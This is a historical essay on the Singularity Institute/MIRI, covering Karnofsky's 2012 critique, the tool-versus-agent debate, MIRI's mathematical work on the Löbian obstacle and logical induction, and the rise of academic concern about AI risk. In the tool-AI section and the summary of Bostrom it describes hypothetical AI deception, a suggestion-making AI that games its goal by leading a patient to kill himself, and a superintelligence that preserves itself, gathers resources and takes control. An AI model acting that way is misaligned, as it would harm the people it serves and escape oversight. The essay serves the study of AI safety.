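In a comment that a LessWrong member reposted in *GiveWell interview with major SIAI donor Jaan Tallinn*, Karnofsky concluded that he and Tallinn disagreed more about philosophy and how people would use AI than about computer science. If so, his lack of technical training mattered less. He had held back from debating the institute's ideas because he thought others were better qualified, but by 2012 he no longer accepted that his objections were a layman's misunderstandings.

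### Tools and agents

GiveWell had so far looked for charities that were "proven cost-effective", as GiveWell (2012) put it in a paper for its board. Hardly any research institute could pass that test, however good its work. A new project, GiveWell Labs, was open to any kind of giving, so Karnofsky could no longer say that the Singularity Institute was simply outside GiveWell's scope. In May 2012, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell still did not plan to recommend it. He posted the piece only on LessWrong, after Muehlhauser, Amodei and Cari Tuna had read drafts.

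Karnofsky's first objection was that even an AI designed to be Friendly would be dangerous. He thought that if the institute had a formal argument that its AI's goals were good, and 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked it, switching the AI on would still end in catastrophe more than 90% of the time. The designers might have chosen the wrong values or formalised the right ones badly, or the AI might have a false picture of the world, and the designers could not experiment first. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. Yudkowsky asked how he could know that so many careful people would miss something, arguing that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. Muehlhauser granted that the problem might be too hard for anyone, but said that not trying would be worse.

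Karnofsky thought there was a safer option. Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can take it, change the settings or ignore it. He called software like this a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent":

- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim, and then shows the user that action, its likely results and the alternatives.
- An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action.

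If programmers can separate the calculation from any action taken on its result, they can leave out the instruction to act. The program then has no goal in the world that deceiving people would serve. A tool with general intelligence could even help researchers work out how to build a safe agent, which might make the institute's earlier work unnecessary. Karnofsky was bothered that the institute had published almost nothing on why AGI would have to be an agent.

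Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" is easy to say in English but hard to turn into mathematics. No program can check every possible plan, so its designers have to decide how it searches and what counts as a good suggestion. Many of its plans would also be too complicated for people to check. If it recommended a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people could not verify that the resulting protein would fold as predicted. The designers might therefore reward it for predictions that users understand and that come true. Yudkowsky borrowed a LessWrong reader's example of what could happen then. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

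He also denied that the institute had been negligent. AI researchers and science fiction writers had proposed many "obvious" solutions, and the leading AI textbook discussed AI risk for three and a half pages without mentioning tool AI. Much existing software, such as programs that adjust a car's fuel mix or place trading orders, acts without asking anyone. Either kind of AI would need people who could see where the mathematics might go wrong, and the institute wanted to train them.

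Karnofsky answered that programmers routinely make complicated software understandable to its users. Yudkowsky objected that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. As a harder case, he offered the winning entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought people would struggle to explain its predictions. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of doing so, but neither man had checked. Their underlying disagreement was over how much people can learn about AGI from experience with ordinary software, and they couldn't have settled that by examining any existing program.

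Muehlhauser's simplest argument was that agents are more useful than tools, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh might build an agent. A system administrator made a similar point in the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. When he writes a program that answers a question reliably, he lets it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same, first releasing chatbots that mostly answered questions and then letting similar models browse the web, run code and act for their users. Karnofsky was right, though, that very capable AI could arrive first in a form closer to a tool than to an agent with a formally specified goal.

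His remaining objection was that the institute's work would matter only in a very specific future. He argued that specialised AI might change the world so much before AGI arrived that theories from 2012 would be useless, or that programmers might find that making a system intelligent already involved making it do what people wanted. Muehlhauser replied that the members of a Friendly AI team would be experts on the whole problem, including which research was likely to stay relevant, and that the team would not be committed to one theory.

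This answered the objection but made the institute harder to assess. Karnofsky pointed out that when an organisation has a narrow task, donors can check whether it delivers the particular results it promised. When the task is to reduce AI risk by whatever means turn out to work, donors have less to check and need more confidence in the people. He therefore held the institute to a higher standard.

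### Judging the people

Crowley reposted Karnofsky's assessment of the organisation separately, as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*. Karnofsky wanted some sign that the staff were suited to the work. It did not have to be a doctorate, but he saw no such sign in their qualifications or achievements.

Karnofsky thought that, given how much was at stake if the institute was right, a well-argued case should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement from either agreeing with the institute's specific views. Their Singularity Summit talks made him think they disagreed with it. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and Kurzweil seemed to think safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky thought they might have supported the institute because they liked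 the Summit. Clear statements from them supporting its arguments would have changed his mind somewhat.

Muehlhauser conceded that the institute lacked impressive endorsements and said it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He was prouder of the AI textbook, which discussed work by Yudkowsky and Omohundro but not the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics. The coverage was fairly good evidence that AI experts had noticed the work, but it didn't show that they endorsed it.

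Karnofsky also objected to the staff's apparent belief that they were more rational than other people. Their supporters cited the Sequences, Yudkowsky's LessWrong essays on how to reason well. Karnofsky had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. But they were *about* rationality, and he compared them to essays on what makes a good basketball player, which don't show that the author can play. He thought better evidence would be successful businesses, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power. Without such evidence, the belief could do harm, because staff who think their critics are less rational have a reason not to re-examine their own arguments.

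Muehlhauser said this misunderstood the term. He argued that rationality, as cognitive scientists define it, only weakly predicts success, and that inheriting a billion dollars is a more reliable way to succeed. Karnofsky thought rationality strongly predicted success among people as privileged as the institute's supporters. Muehlhauser replied that the studies he had in mind were already of privileged Westerners, but he conceded that the institute's staff, including himself, had often overestimated their own rationality.

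Muehlhauser conceded much of the rest. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, and quoted a writer who had tried to summarise Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson and found too little in it to work with. Karnofsky had complained that the staff spent most of their time on things other than AI or theory. Muehlhauser said the institute had needed to attract supporters before it could afford a research team. The theft of $118,803 in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget, also bothered Karnofsky. Muehlhauser replied that the institute had won judgments against two former employees for the full amount, though it had recovered only several thousand dollars so far, and that more people now checked the accounts.

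In the comments on Karnofsky's post, Muehlhauser was even blunter about the earlier management. When he became executive director and phoned the institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Many of his improvements came from *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the people he had hoped would run it hadn't managed to either. A commenter inferred that if the staff had neglected the basic books on running a charity, they might also have neglected the basics where they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

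### Which of these tests were fair?

A LessWrong reader had described in 2011 why newcomers to any field have difficulty showing that they reason well. In fields where people quickly find out whether they were right, the competition is already very good, so a newcomer who reasons well can't easily stand out. In other fields, a newcomer might do better than everybody else, but no one could tell. Friendly AI was an extreme case, since Muehlhauser was talking about forecasts 30 years ahead.

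Clear writing was the fairest of Karnofsky's tests, because a reader can judge an argument long before anyone knows whether its conclusion is true. Muehlhauser cited a lack of resources, and nobody could answer every objection, but the institute had already published a great deal. It was also fair to ask for endorsements from people who had studied the work and were competent to judge it. A decision theorist could have written an assessment of *Timeless Decision Theory* in 2012, whereas a statement from Thiel would have shown only that a successful investor was convinced.

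Commercial products were a poor test of the staff's abilities. Building translation software would have shown little about whether they could do Friendly AI research, and would have taken them away from it. Muehlhauser made this point himself, and it is a better defence than the secrecy the staff had given as a reason in 2011. Wealth and power would be an even worse test of a mathematician or philosopher. But the staff claimed to be unusually good at reasoning in general, so it was reasonable to ask whether this had helped them with anything else. If rationality does as little for people's success as Muehlhauser said, donors also had less reason to be impressed by it.

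Muehlhauser himself mentioned that FHI had peer-reviewed publications and awards, even though it worked on equally distant questions. The publications and awards could not show that FHI's forecasts were right, but they did show that outsiders had examined some of its work.

### The reception on LessWrong

Karnofsky told donors who cared about extinction risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account for giving to charities later, rather than give it to the institute for now. He offered to read up to 50,000 words of official replies and said better achievements or endorsements might also change his mind.

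The institute recruited many of its supporters on LessWrong, whose members often complained that outsiders dismissed AI risk without understanding it. But they made Karnofsky's post the most-upvoted article in the site's history, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*. It helped that he had clearly read the material and was polite. Some readers attributed the votes to his status as a prominent outsider. One thought the criticisms had been "bubbling beneath the surface" for a long time and that he had merely summarised them. Another replied that he had often read on LessWrong that people should donate to the institute, and that Karnofsky had largely persuaded him otherwise. The votes show that members valued the criticism, but they don't show how many stopped donating.

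Karnofsky kept his position after reading the replies. He later changed his mind in part, and Open Philanthropy made grants to the institute. He stayed in touch with the institute as it turned to mathematical research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), he asked who there was working on what. Yudkowsky said he would next write up a set of unsolved Friendly AI problems, and might post the first draft on Facebook to save time.

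## The turn to mathematics, 2013 to 2016

In October 2013, Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that he was about to write up the unsolved problems of Friendly AI. The write-up was part of a plan that MIRI had adopted that spring. MIRI had sold the Summit and moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, which left research as its only programme. In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) announced that it would work mainly on the mathematics of Friendly AI and put less effort into outreach and into papers that explain AI risk to newcomers.

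### Why mathematics

MIRI doubted that more outreach would achieve much. FHI, at Oxford, was doing more of it, a new centre at Cambridge was starting to, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university. Muehlhauser had argued for publishing in journals, hoping this would make MIRI's explanatory papers useful, but few people came across them in journals or books. They were useful mainly because thousands read them on MIRI's website and the staff sent them to dozens of contacts each month. Bostrom was also about to publish a book on the subject, so another introduction would add little.

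MIRI chose to concentrate on mathematics rather than on forecasting and strategy, or on the philosophy of Friendly AI, for two reasons. Very few people could do good strategic or philosophical work, so it was hard to buy. Academics also seldom took up strategic work, because it crossed disciplines, was speculative, and rested on assumptions that many of them rejected. A mathematician with the right background, however, can quickly understand a precisely stated problem, and may want to work on it without believing that AI is dangerous.

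The institute hoped that the philosophical problems would eventually become mathematical ones. Claude Shannon had done this in 1948, when he turned the vague notion of information into a mathematical theory.

### The Löbian obstacle

The first problem MIRI offered to mathematicians was about an AI that rewrites itself or builds a better AI to replace it. Yudkowsky wanted the AI's goals to survive a long series of such changes. In a LessWrong post, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, he argued that statistical testing was unsuitable for changes that could end in catastrophe, because the risks accumulate. If each of 1,000 changes had an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the goals, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving all of them. A mathematical proof carries no such risk at each step, as long as its axioms are true. He and Marcello Herreshoff, who worked at Google,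 therefore studied an imaginary AI that acts only when it has proved that the action serves its goal.

Suppose that this AI is considering a successor that works in the same way but is more intelligent. It can't check all the successor's actions beforehand, so it has to reason about them in general:

1. The successor will act only when it has proved that the action serves the goal.
2. Whatever the successor proves is true.
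3. Therefore the successor's actions will serve the goal.

The AI cannot prove the second step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof in the system, it is true" only when it can already prove the statement, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains. For example, if the system could prove that any proof of 0 = 1 would be correct, it could also prove 0 = 1, and all its proofs would be worthless. So no consistent system can prove that everything it proves is true.

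The AI can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, but each successor can then approve only one weaker than itself. A LessWrong reader compared this to telomeres, the ends of chromosomes, which shorten when a cell divides. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. Their 2013 draft, about 20,000 words long, gives technical ways to avoid it, but they considered the underlying puzzle only partly solved. How an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve its successors remained open.

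A simple way around the obstacle is to start with a system strong enough for any chosen number of successors. Nate Soares, who by then ran MIRI, granted that this helps in a sense, but explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that MIRI had no plans to run such machines. MIRI regarded the obstacle as a symptom of something that nobody understood about reasoning, and wanted to find out what that was. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), the mathematician Nik Weaver suggested allowing the second machine to think but not to act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some of its code off limits.

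### A language that describes its own probabilities

MIRI held its first research workshop in November 2012, with four participants: Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Mihály Bárász of Google, and Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley. Christiano brought an idea for getting around a theorem that Alfred Tarski published in 1936. Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain a word that correctly picks out its own true sentences. If it could, the language could express "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it were false.

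Christiano replaced truth with probability. In his scheme, the language can describe the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the language's own sentences. This seems to lead to the same problem, and Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives an example: "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you assign it 20%, it is true, so you should have been certain of it. If you assign it 50%, it is false, so you should have assigned it zero.

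The solution is for the reasoner to know its own probabilities almost, but not quite, exactly. It gives the statement a probability of 30%. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99% and 30.01%, or in any narrower range around 30%, but it doesn't know whether the probability is slightly under 30%. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the probability is under 30%. Since that is exactly what the statement means, 30% is the right probability for it.

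The general rule covers any sentence φ and any two numbers a and b. If the probability P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, the reasoner must be certain that it does:

a < P(φ) < b ⇒ P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The four spent most of the week proving that one version after another would fail. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that worked. They used a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that suitable probabilities exist but gives no way to compute them. Yudkowsky warned that they had not yet shown whether the result would help a self-modifying AI get past the Löbian obstacle.

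MIRI described the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem and put a draft on its blog. Within hours, several professional mathematicians had read and commented on it, including Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The mathematical physicist John Baez wrote about it twice. MIRI cited Gowers's comment in its strategy as evidence that mathematics could get academics' attention faster than its other work did. This was good evidence, since MIRI had spent years trying to interest academics in Friendly AI. But a blog comment is not a review, and a logician could find the loophole interesting without thinking about AI.

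Readers could also correct the draft in a way that they could not correct the institute's essays. A LessWrong reader noticed that the main theorem, as stated, was trivial, because anyone could satisfy it by giving every sentence a probability of 0 or 1. The proof established the stronger claim that the authors had intended, and they fixed the statement by adding one small missing mark.

Some readers drew larger conclusions from the interest of Baez and Gowers. One wrote that it had made him considerably more confident that MIRI could do original mathematics and that it would succeed in its mission, though he still thought success unlikely. His first conclusion was reasonable, but greater confidence in the mission also required some reason to think that this mathematics would make AI safer.

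### Workshops and proceedings

MIRI expected later workshops to cost about $5,000 each, and regarded them as a cheap way to find out who worked well on its problems before hiring. MIRI (2013) listed 12 participants for the second workshop, in April 2013, and all except Yudkowsky came from universities or Google. One of them, Andrew Critch of Berkeley, was on MIRI's staff by 2016. People without doctorates still led the institute, but mathematicians with academic training were now doing much of its research.

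Christiano presented the truth result to Harvard's logic seminar in October 2013, according to MIRI (2013). Within days of the sixth workshop, in December, the participants posted seven short write-ups, because earlier results had taken so long to appear even as drafts.

Many papers stayed on MIRI's website or on arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Others went through review and came out in conference proceedings:

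- Benja Fallenstein and Soares took the Löbian obstacle to the 2014 conference on artificial general intelligence, with *Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They also described the opposite failure, in which an agent's faulty reasoning lets it put off an important task forever.
- Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar presented a partial form of self-trust for HOL, a program that checks proofs, at a 2015 conference on interactive theorem proving.
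- Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano published a paper on the foundations of game theory at a 2015 conference on logic and rationality.
- Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published in 2016 at Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, an established AI conference.

Three of these meetings were outside the small AGI series that had taken the institute's papers in 2011. Their reviewers could accept a paper because it was correct and interesting to specialists. Soares recalled that the paper on HOL left out the AI motivation entirely. MIRI's strategy was meant to work this way, but reviewers therefore did not have to consider whether the motivation made sense.

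### Logical induction

Participants in the December 2013 workshop had worked on how to assign a probability to a mathematical statement that nobody has proved or disproved, and this problem led to the best-known result of these years. Suppose a property holds for exactly 90% of the numbers up to 10^100, and you can't calculate whether a particular large number has it. A probability of 90% seems right, but *Results from MIRI's December workshop* reported that the best existing method failed to give it.

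Ordinary probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. By the rules of probability, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because in logic a true statement follows from anything. An ideal reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, before doing any calculation.

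Their solution treats probabilities as prices in a market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a statement a probability of 50% has to buy or sell the share at 50 cents. A slow program proves theorems one after another, which settles the bets. The traders are all the strategies that a computer can work out reasonably fast (in "polynomial time"). The reasoner meets the *logical induction criterion* if none of these traders can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

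Suppose the reasoner charges 20 cents for each share in "this digit of π is a 7", for digits it can't calculate yet. A trader sells one share for each of 1,000 digits and collects $200. If about a tenth of the digits turn out to be 7s, the trader pays out about $100 and keeps the other $100. The trader can repeat this forever, so the reasoner fails the criterion. At 5 cents, another trader would buy 1,000 shares for $50 and receive about $100. The price has to settle near 10 cents, where neither trader can rely on a profit. The reasoner has then learned the right probability without a proof that a tenth of π's digits are 7s, which nobody had in 2016.

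The same pressure makes the reasoner's prices consistent with logic. Suppose it prices a share of "this program outputs 0" at 60 cents and a share of "this program outputs 1" at 70 cents. The program cannot output both, so a trader who sells one share of each collects $1.30 and pays out at most $1. Such trades push the two prices down until they total about $1 or less, even if nobody has run the program.

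Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that a computer can meet the criterion. Their algorithm combines the fast traders into one giant trader and looks each day for prices at which that trader would not buy or sell anything. If the giant trader can't exploit the prices, neither can any of the traders inside it.

The paper lists 17 properties that other researchers had wanted from such a reasoner. The algorithm has 12 of them, though the authors designed it for only two and proved that the other ten follow. This is a good sign that the criterion captures something real about reasoning. One of the ten is a form of self-trust, in which the reasoner learns to expect its later beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones. This was progress on the problem that the Löbian obstacle had exposed, which is that a system relying only on proof cannot have full confidence in its own conclusions.

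But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the paper called its account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Most of the guarantees also apply only in the long run, so the reasoner can be badly wrong on any particular day.

Mathematicians discussed the paper on a group blog, where Yuan (2016) introduced it in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*. Yuan had been on the list for MIRI's April 2013 workshop, so was not a complete outsider. David Corfield, who had written a book on the philosophy of mathematics, was more interested in how mathematicians come to believe a conjecture, often by analogy with something they have already proved. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, answered that the algorithm would learn from any analogy that a fast program could turn into explicit predictions. Mike Shulman, a commenter, found this interesting "at least philosophically"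 but doubted that many real analogies were so precise. They could argue about this without agreeing about AI risk. In 2017 a shorter version by the same five authors, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared in the proceedings of TARK, a conference on the theory of rationality and knowledge.

### Correctness and relevance

A proof shows that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem will help anyone make an AI safe. MIRI chose mathematics partly because mathematicians could judge the work without considering its usefulness for safety.

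In the LessWrong comments on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, one reader was impressed that MIRI was finally publishing technical research, because a year earlier it had seemed to be spending its money on Harry Potter fan fiction. Yudkowsky was writing a long Harry Potter story at the time. Another commenter, Jonah, thought there were so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them would almost certainly prove irrelevant. He asked why MIRI's model was a better guide than treating a self-improving AI as something like the Chinese economy. A graduate student pointed out that nearly all learning is a kind of self-modification. He doubted that an AI could prove its changes safe or would need to, and he expected researchers to solve most of MIRI's problems as a side effect of more basic work on AI.

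Bill Hibbard, who had won the institute's prize in 2012, made a different objection in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He argued that an AI that proves things about the outside world has to start from assumed probabilities, so its proofs are no more reliable than a statistical calculation from the same assumptions.

Yudkowsky conceded that it was "neither obvious nor certain" that work on Löb's theorem would bring anyone closer to Friendly AI. He defended the work by comparing the problem to chess. A description of how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion. But he argued that people who can't give even that description are confused about chess and have no hope of writing a program that plays well on a real computer. He thought the same might be true of self-modifying AI. The comparison is fair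 but limited, because everybody knew the rules of chess, and therefore what a simplified version had to preserve, while in 2013 nobody knew what advanced AI would look like.

Soares gave a fuller defence in 2016, after Open Philanthropy's reviewers had judged several MIRI papers mostly unfavourably. He agreed that practical AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, but said MIRI used it because it was the main tool mathematics had for handling claims such as "this program outputs 7". Real systems would use approximations, but he argued that an approximation of a method that wouldn't work even in ideal form probably wouldn't work well either. He also thought that making very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons would be much harder than Open Philanthropy's advisers expected.

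He acknowledged that MIRI chose its problems largely by mathematical intuition, and that this intuition was very hard to pass on to other people. That was one reason its conversations with Open Philanthropy had needed so much depth. So although outsiders could check MIRI's proofs more easily than its earlier essays, its choice of problems was about as hard for them to judge as those essays had been.

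Yudkowsky went further in an email that Soares attached to his comments, writing that he expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they were open. He thought a method that worked in a real AI would probably have a very simple core, and that where MIRI's proofs looked hard, its researchers were "flailing around". If he was right, a safe AI would be least likely to use the kind of difficult proof that tends to impress mathematicians.

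Other researchers have kept working on the Löbian obstacle. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes two logics that avoid it. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses it for self-improving language models and accepts approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had also left open a question about agents that reason with probabilities, which took much longer than the 2013 workshops had suggested. Twelve years later, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketched what they called basic results on it.

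## Support from professors and famous scientists, 2008 to 2016

Few people could judge MIRI's theorems or its choice of problems, but anyone could see that an Oxford professor or Stephen Hawking was worried about AI. Between 2008 and 2016, quite a few people with strong credentials took up the subject. Some supported what the Singularity Institute had been saying for years, and others supported much milder claims.

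The institute's own claims were fairly specific. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that its purpose was to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion". The institute also held that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous by default, and that people had to work out how to make one Friendly well before anybody could build it. A researcher could easily think that AI systems should be more reliable without believing any of this.

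### Oxford's name and the institute's freedom

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Singularity Institute openly divided the work between them. At a question session in Oxford on 10 October 2011, which a LessWrong member posted as *New Q&A by Nick Bostrom*, someone asked Bostrom how the two organisations were related. He answered that it helped to have one platform inside academia and one outside. Being at Oxford, he said, made it much easier to get academics' attention, recruit young researchers and reach policymakers and journalists. The Singularity Institute had no large bureaucracy above it, so he thought it could more easily hire people with "non-standard backgrounds".

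Muehlhauser had said much the same a few weeks earlier, and his *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) quotes Bostrom's answer. Muehlhauser said FHI could "bring credibility" to the subject through peer-reviewed papers and Oxford University Press books, while the Singularity Institute could do research that the mainstream considered weird and find recruits through a Harry Potter story.

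The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Final Report* states that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record and a clear discipline, and that FHI began with none of these. In 2005 the technology writer James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, and Ough reports that a small part of it paid for a few people at FHI for three years. So a donor's money, rather than earlier work on the subject, gave FHI Oxford's name and brought these questions into a famous university before academics had shown much interest in them.

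FHI then used its position to publish much more than the Singularity Institute. In September 2011 Kaj Sotala, who was deciding where to donate, compared the two institutes' output in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. FHI's own report highlighted 22 journal articles and counted another 34 book chapters. The Singularity Institute's website listed 15 papers from the same years, which had one citation between them on Google Scholar. The two organisations' budgets were fairly close, with FHI having about $711,000 for the year to September 2009 and the Singularity Institute taking in $628,000 in 2009.

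But most of FHI's articles were not about AI. Of their 59 citations, 39 went to a single article on drugs and other methods for improving thinking. According to Muehlhauser, by the summer of 2012 FHI had concentrated its research on AI risk for only nine months. FHI had earned its academic standing largely through work on other topics, and that standing carried over when it turned to AI.

By 2013 MIRI was leaving most outreach to FHI and the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, partly because of their "elite university prestige". Jaan Tallinn, one of MIRI's main donors, co-founded CSER.

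### A sceptical panel and a friendlier textbook

AI researchers first examined the subject formally in 2008, when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 panel members, nearly all of them well-known AI researchers and none from FHI or the Singularity Institute. They met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

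In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the co-chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over AI. They attributed such ideas to futurists, science fiction authors and the general public. They mentioned Kurzweil, but not Yudkowsky, Bostrom or either institute. The group on these questions suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely and that scientists were comfortable. It also wanted attention to return to shorter-term problems.

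This is boundary-work of the kind Gieryn described, and it came when he would have predicted. The panel's members had noticed public attention moving towards non-experts, and the report mentions Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* and a forthcoming film of it. The interim report gives hardly any reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, except that progress in AI had been gradual and researchers found it somewhat disappointing, so readers had to rely on the panel's credentials.

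The panel did support more research on how to understand and verify what complex computer systems will do, so that they surprise people less often. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. At least one member, the machine learning researcher David McAllester, was much more worried than the summary suggests. He chaired the discussion of long-term control. The Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) cites a newspaper in which he said machines would inevitably design better versions of themselves and called this "incredibly dangerous".

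A few months after the panel's report, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig of Google published the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook that Muehlhauser later cited to Karnofsky. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013) quotes the textbook's section on risks at length and says that 1,200 universities use the book. The section has a paragraph or two on each of five risks, including unemployment, and far more on the possible end of the human race.

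Russell and Norvig explain why it is hard to give a machine the right goal. For example, a machine with the goal of minimising human suffering might kill everybody, because living people will always find some way to suffer. They worry most about systems that learn, since these may turn into something their designers did not intend. They then quote Good on the intelligence explosion and summarise one of Yudkowsky's two chapters from 2008, in which he argues that designers should build in friendliness from the start and expect their own designs to have flaws.

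They then describe the task as setting up "checks and balances" for evolving AI systems. Yudkowsky did not usually put it that way, and one LessWrong reader wondered whether they had misread him. They conclude that even a program meant only to play chess needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

Russell and Norvig's discussion was much closer to the Singularity Institute's claims than anything in the panel's report. They treated the danger as real enough to teach to students, though they described Yudkowsky's proposal without saying that it would work. Their discussion also gives some support to Muehlhauser's argument for academic publishing, because the work they summarised was one of the few that the institute had published with a university press.

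### Hawking's article and Bostrom's book

Chalmers had brought the subject to philosophers in 2010, and in 2014 it reached a much larger public. That spring, the film *Transcendence* prompted Hawking, Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek (a Nobel laureate) to write a newspaper article about AI. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and might be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks. They complained that hardly anyone was doing serious research on this outside a few small nonprofit institutes, and named four, including MIRI.

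Hawking, Russell and their two co-authors endorsed the institute's main worry in terms almost as strong as its own. But three of the four were physicists. By Collins and Evans's rule, Hawking had no more authority on AI than any other citizen, though his fame drew readers to the article. Only Russell could explain from his own work how AI systems pursue goals.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out with Oxford University Press a few months later. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His main argument runs roughly as follows:

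1. Once a machine reaches about human level, it may improve very quickly, so people may have little time to react.
2. A machine can be extremely intelligent and have almost any final goal. Its intelligence will not make it care about people.
3. With almost any goal, it will have reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, as Omohundro had argued.
4. The first superintelligence could therefore take control of the future, and its designers may get only one chance to give it the right goals.

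These are more or less all of the Singularity Institute's claims, and Bostrom also discusses Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in some detail. In 2012 Muehlhauser predicted that the book would "barely scratch the surface" of what the two institutes had worked out in conversation. But people who would not cite a LessWrong post could now cite a book from a leading university press.

Bostrom was cautious about dates. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 defence of his book by Dafoe and Russell, quotes his statement that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was close. This meant critics could not refute the argument just by pointing out how limited existing AI was, but it also made the problem easier to put off.

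### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Its first conference, held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015, had about 80 attendees and no journalists. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists a scientific organising committee of 11, which included Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, Selman and the three founders of DeepMind, but nobody from MIRI or FHI.

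The organisers gave one of the five main sessions to the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk gave talks, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel with Shane Legg of DeepMind, the roboticist Murray Shanahan and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Muehlhauser, Soares and Christiano also attended the conference. The other sessions were on economics, law and when human-level AI might arrive, so an academic could attend without seeming to endorse any view of superintelligence.

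Selman's slides describe how opinion had changed since he co-chaired the AAAI panel. Selman wrote in *Intelligence Explosion* that warnings in 2009 had come "from outside AI" and seemed alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. He attributed this mainly to machines finally beginning to see and hear. He also mentioned the success of neural networks, which many researchers had abandoned, and commercial investment on a scale new to the field.

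None of these reasons came from the Singularity Institute. If Selman was right, many researchers became more willing to listen because of progress in their own field, and might have done so even if Yudkowsky had written nothing. The institute could still claim to have been early, and its ideas were available when researchers started looking for them. Selman thought the most promising direction was to build safeguards into AI systems. He called this "Friendly AI by design" and put Russell's name in brackets after the phrase.

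Nearly everybody at the conference signed an open letter, according to Conn's *2015* (2015), the Future of Life Institute's review of its year. The version in CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated 11 January, already had more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers. Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) calls the conference a landmark and reports that more than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter.

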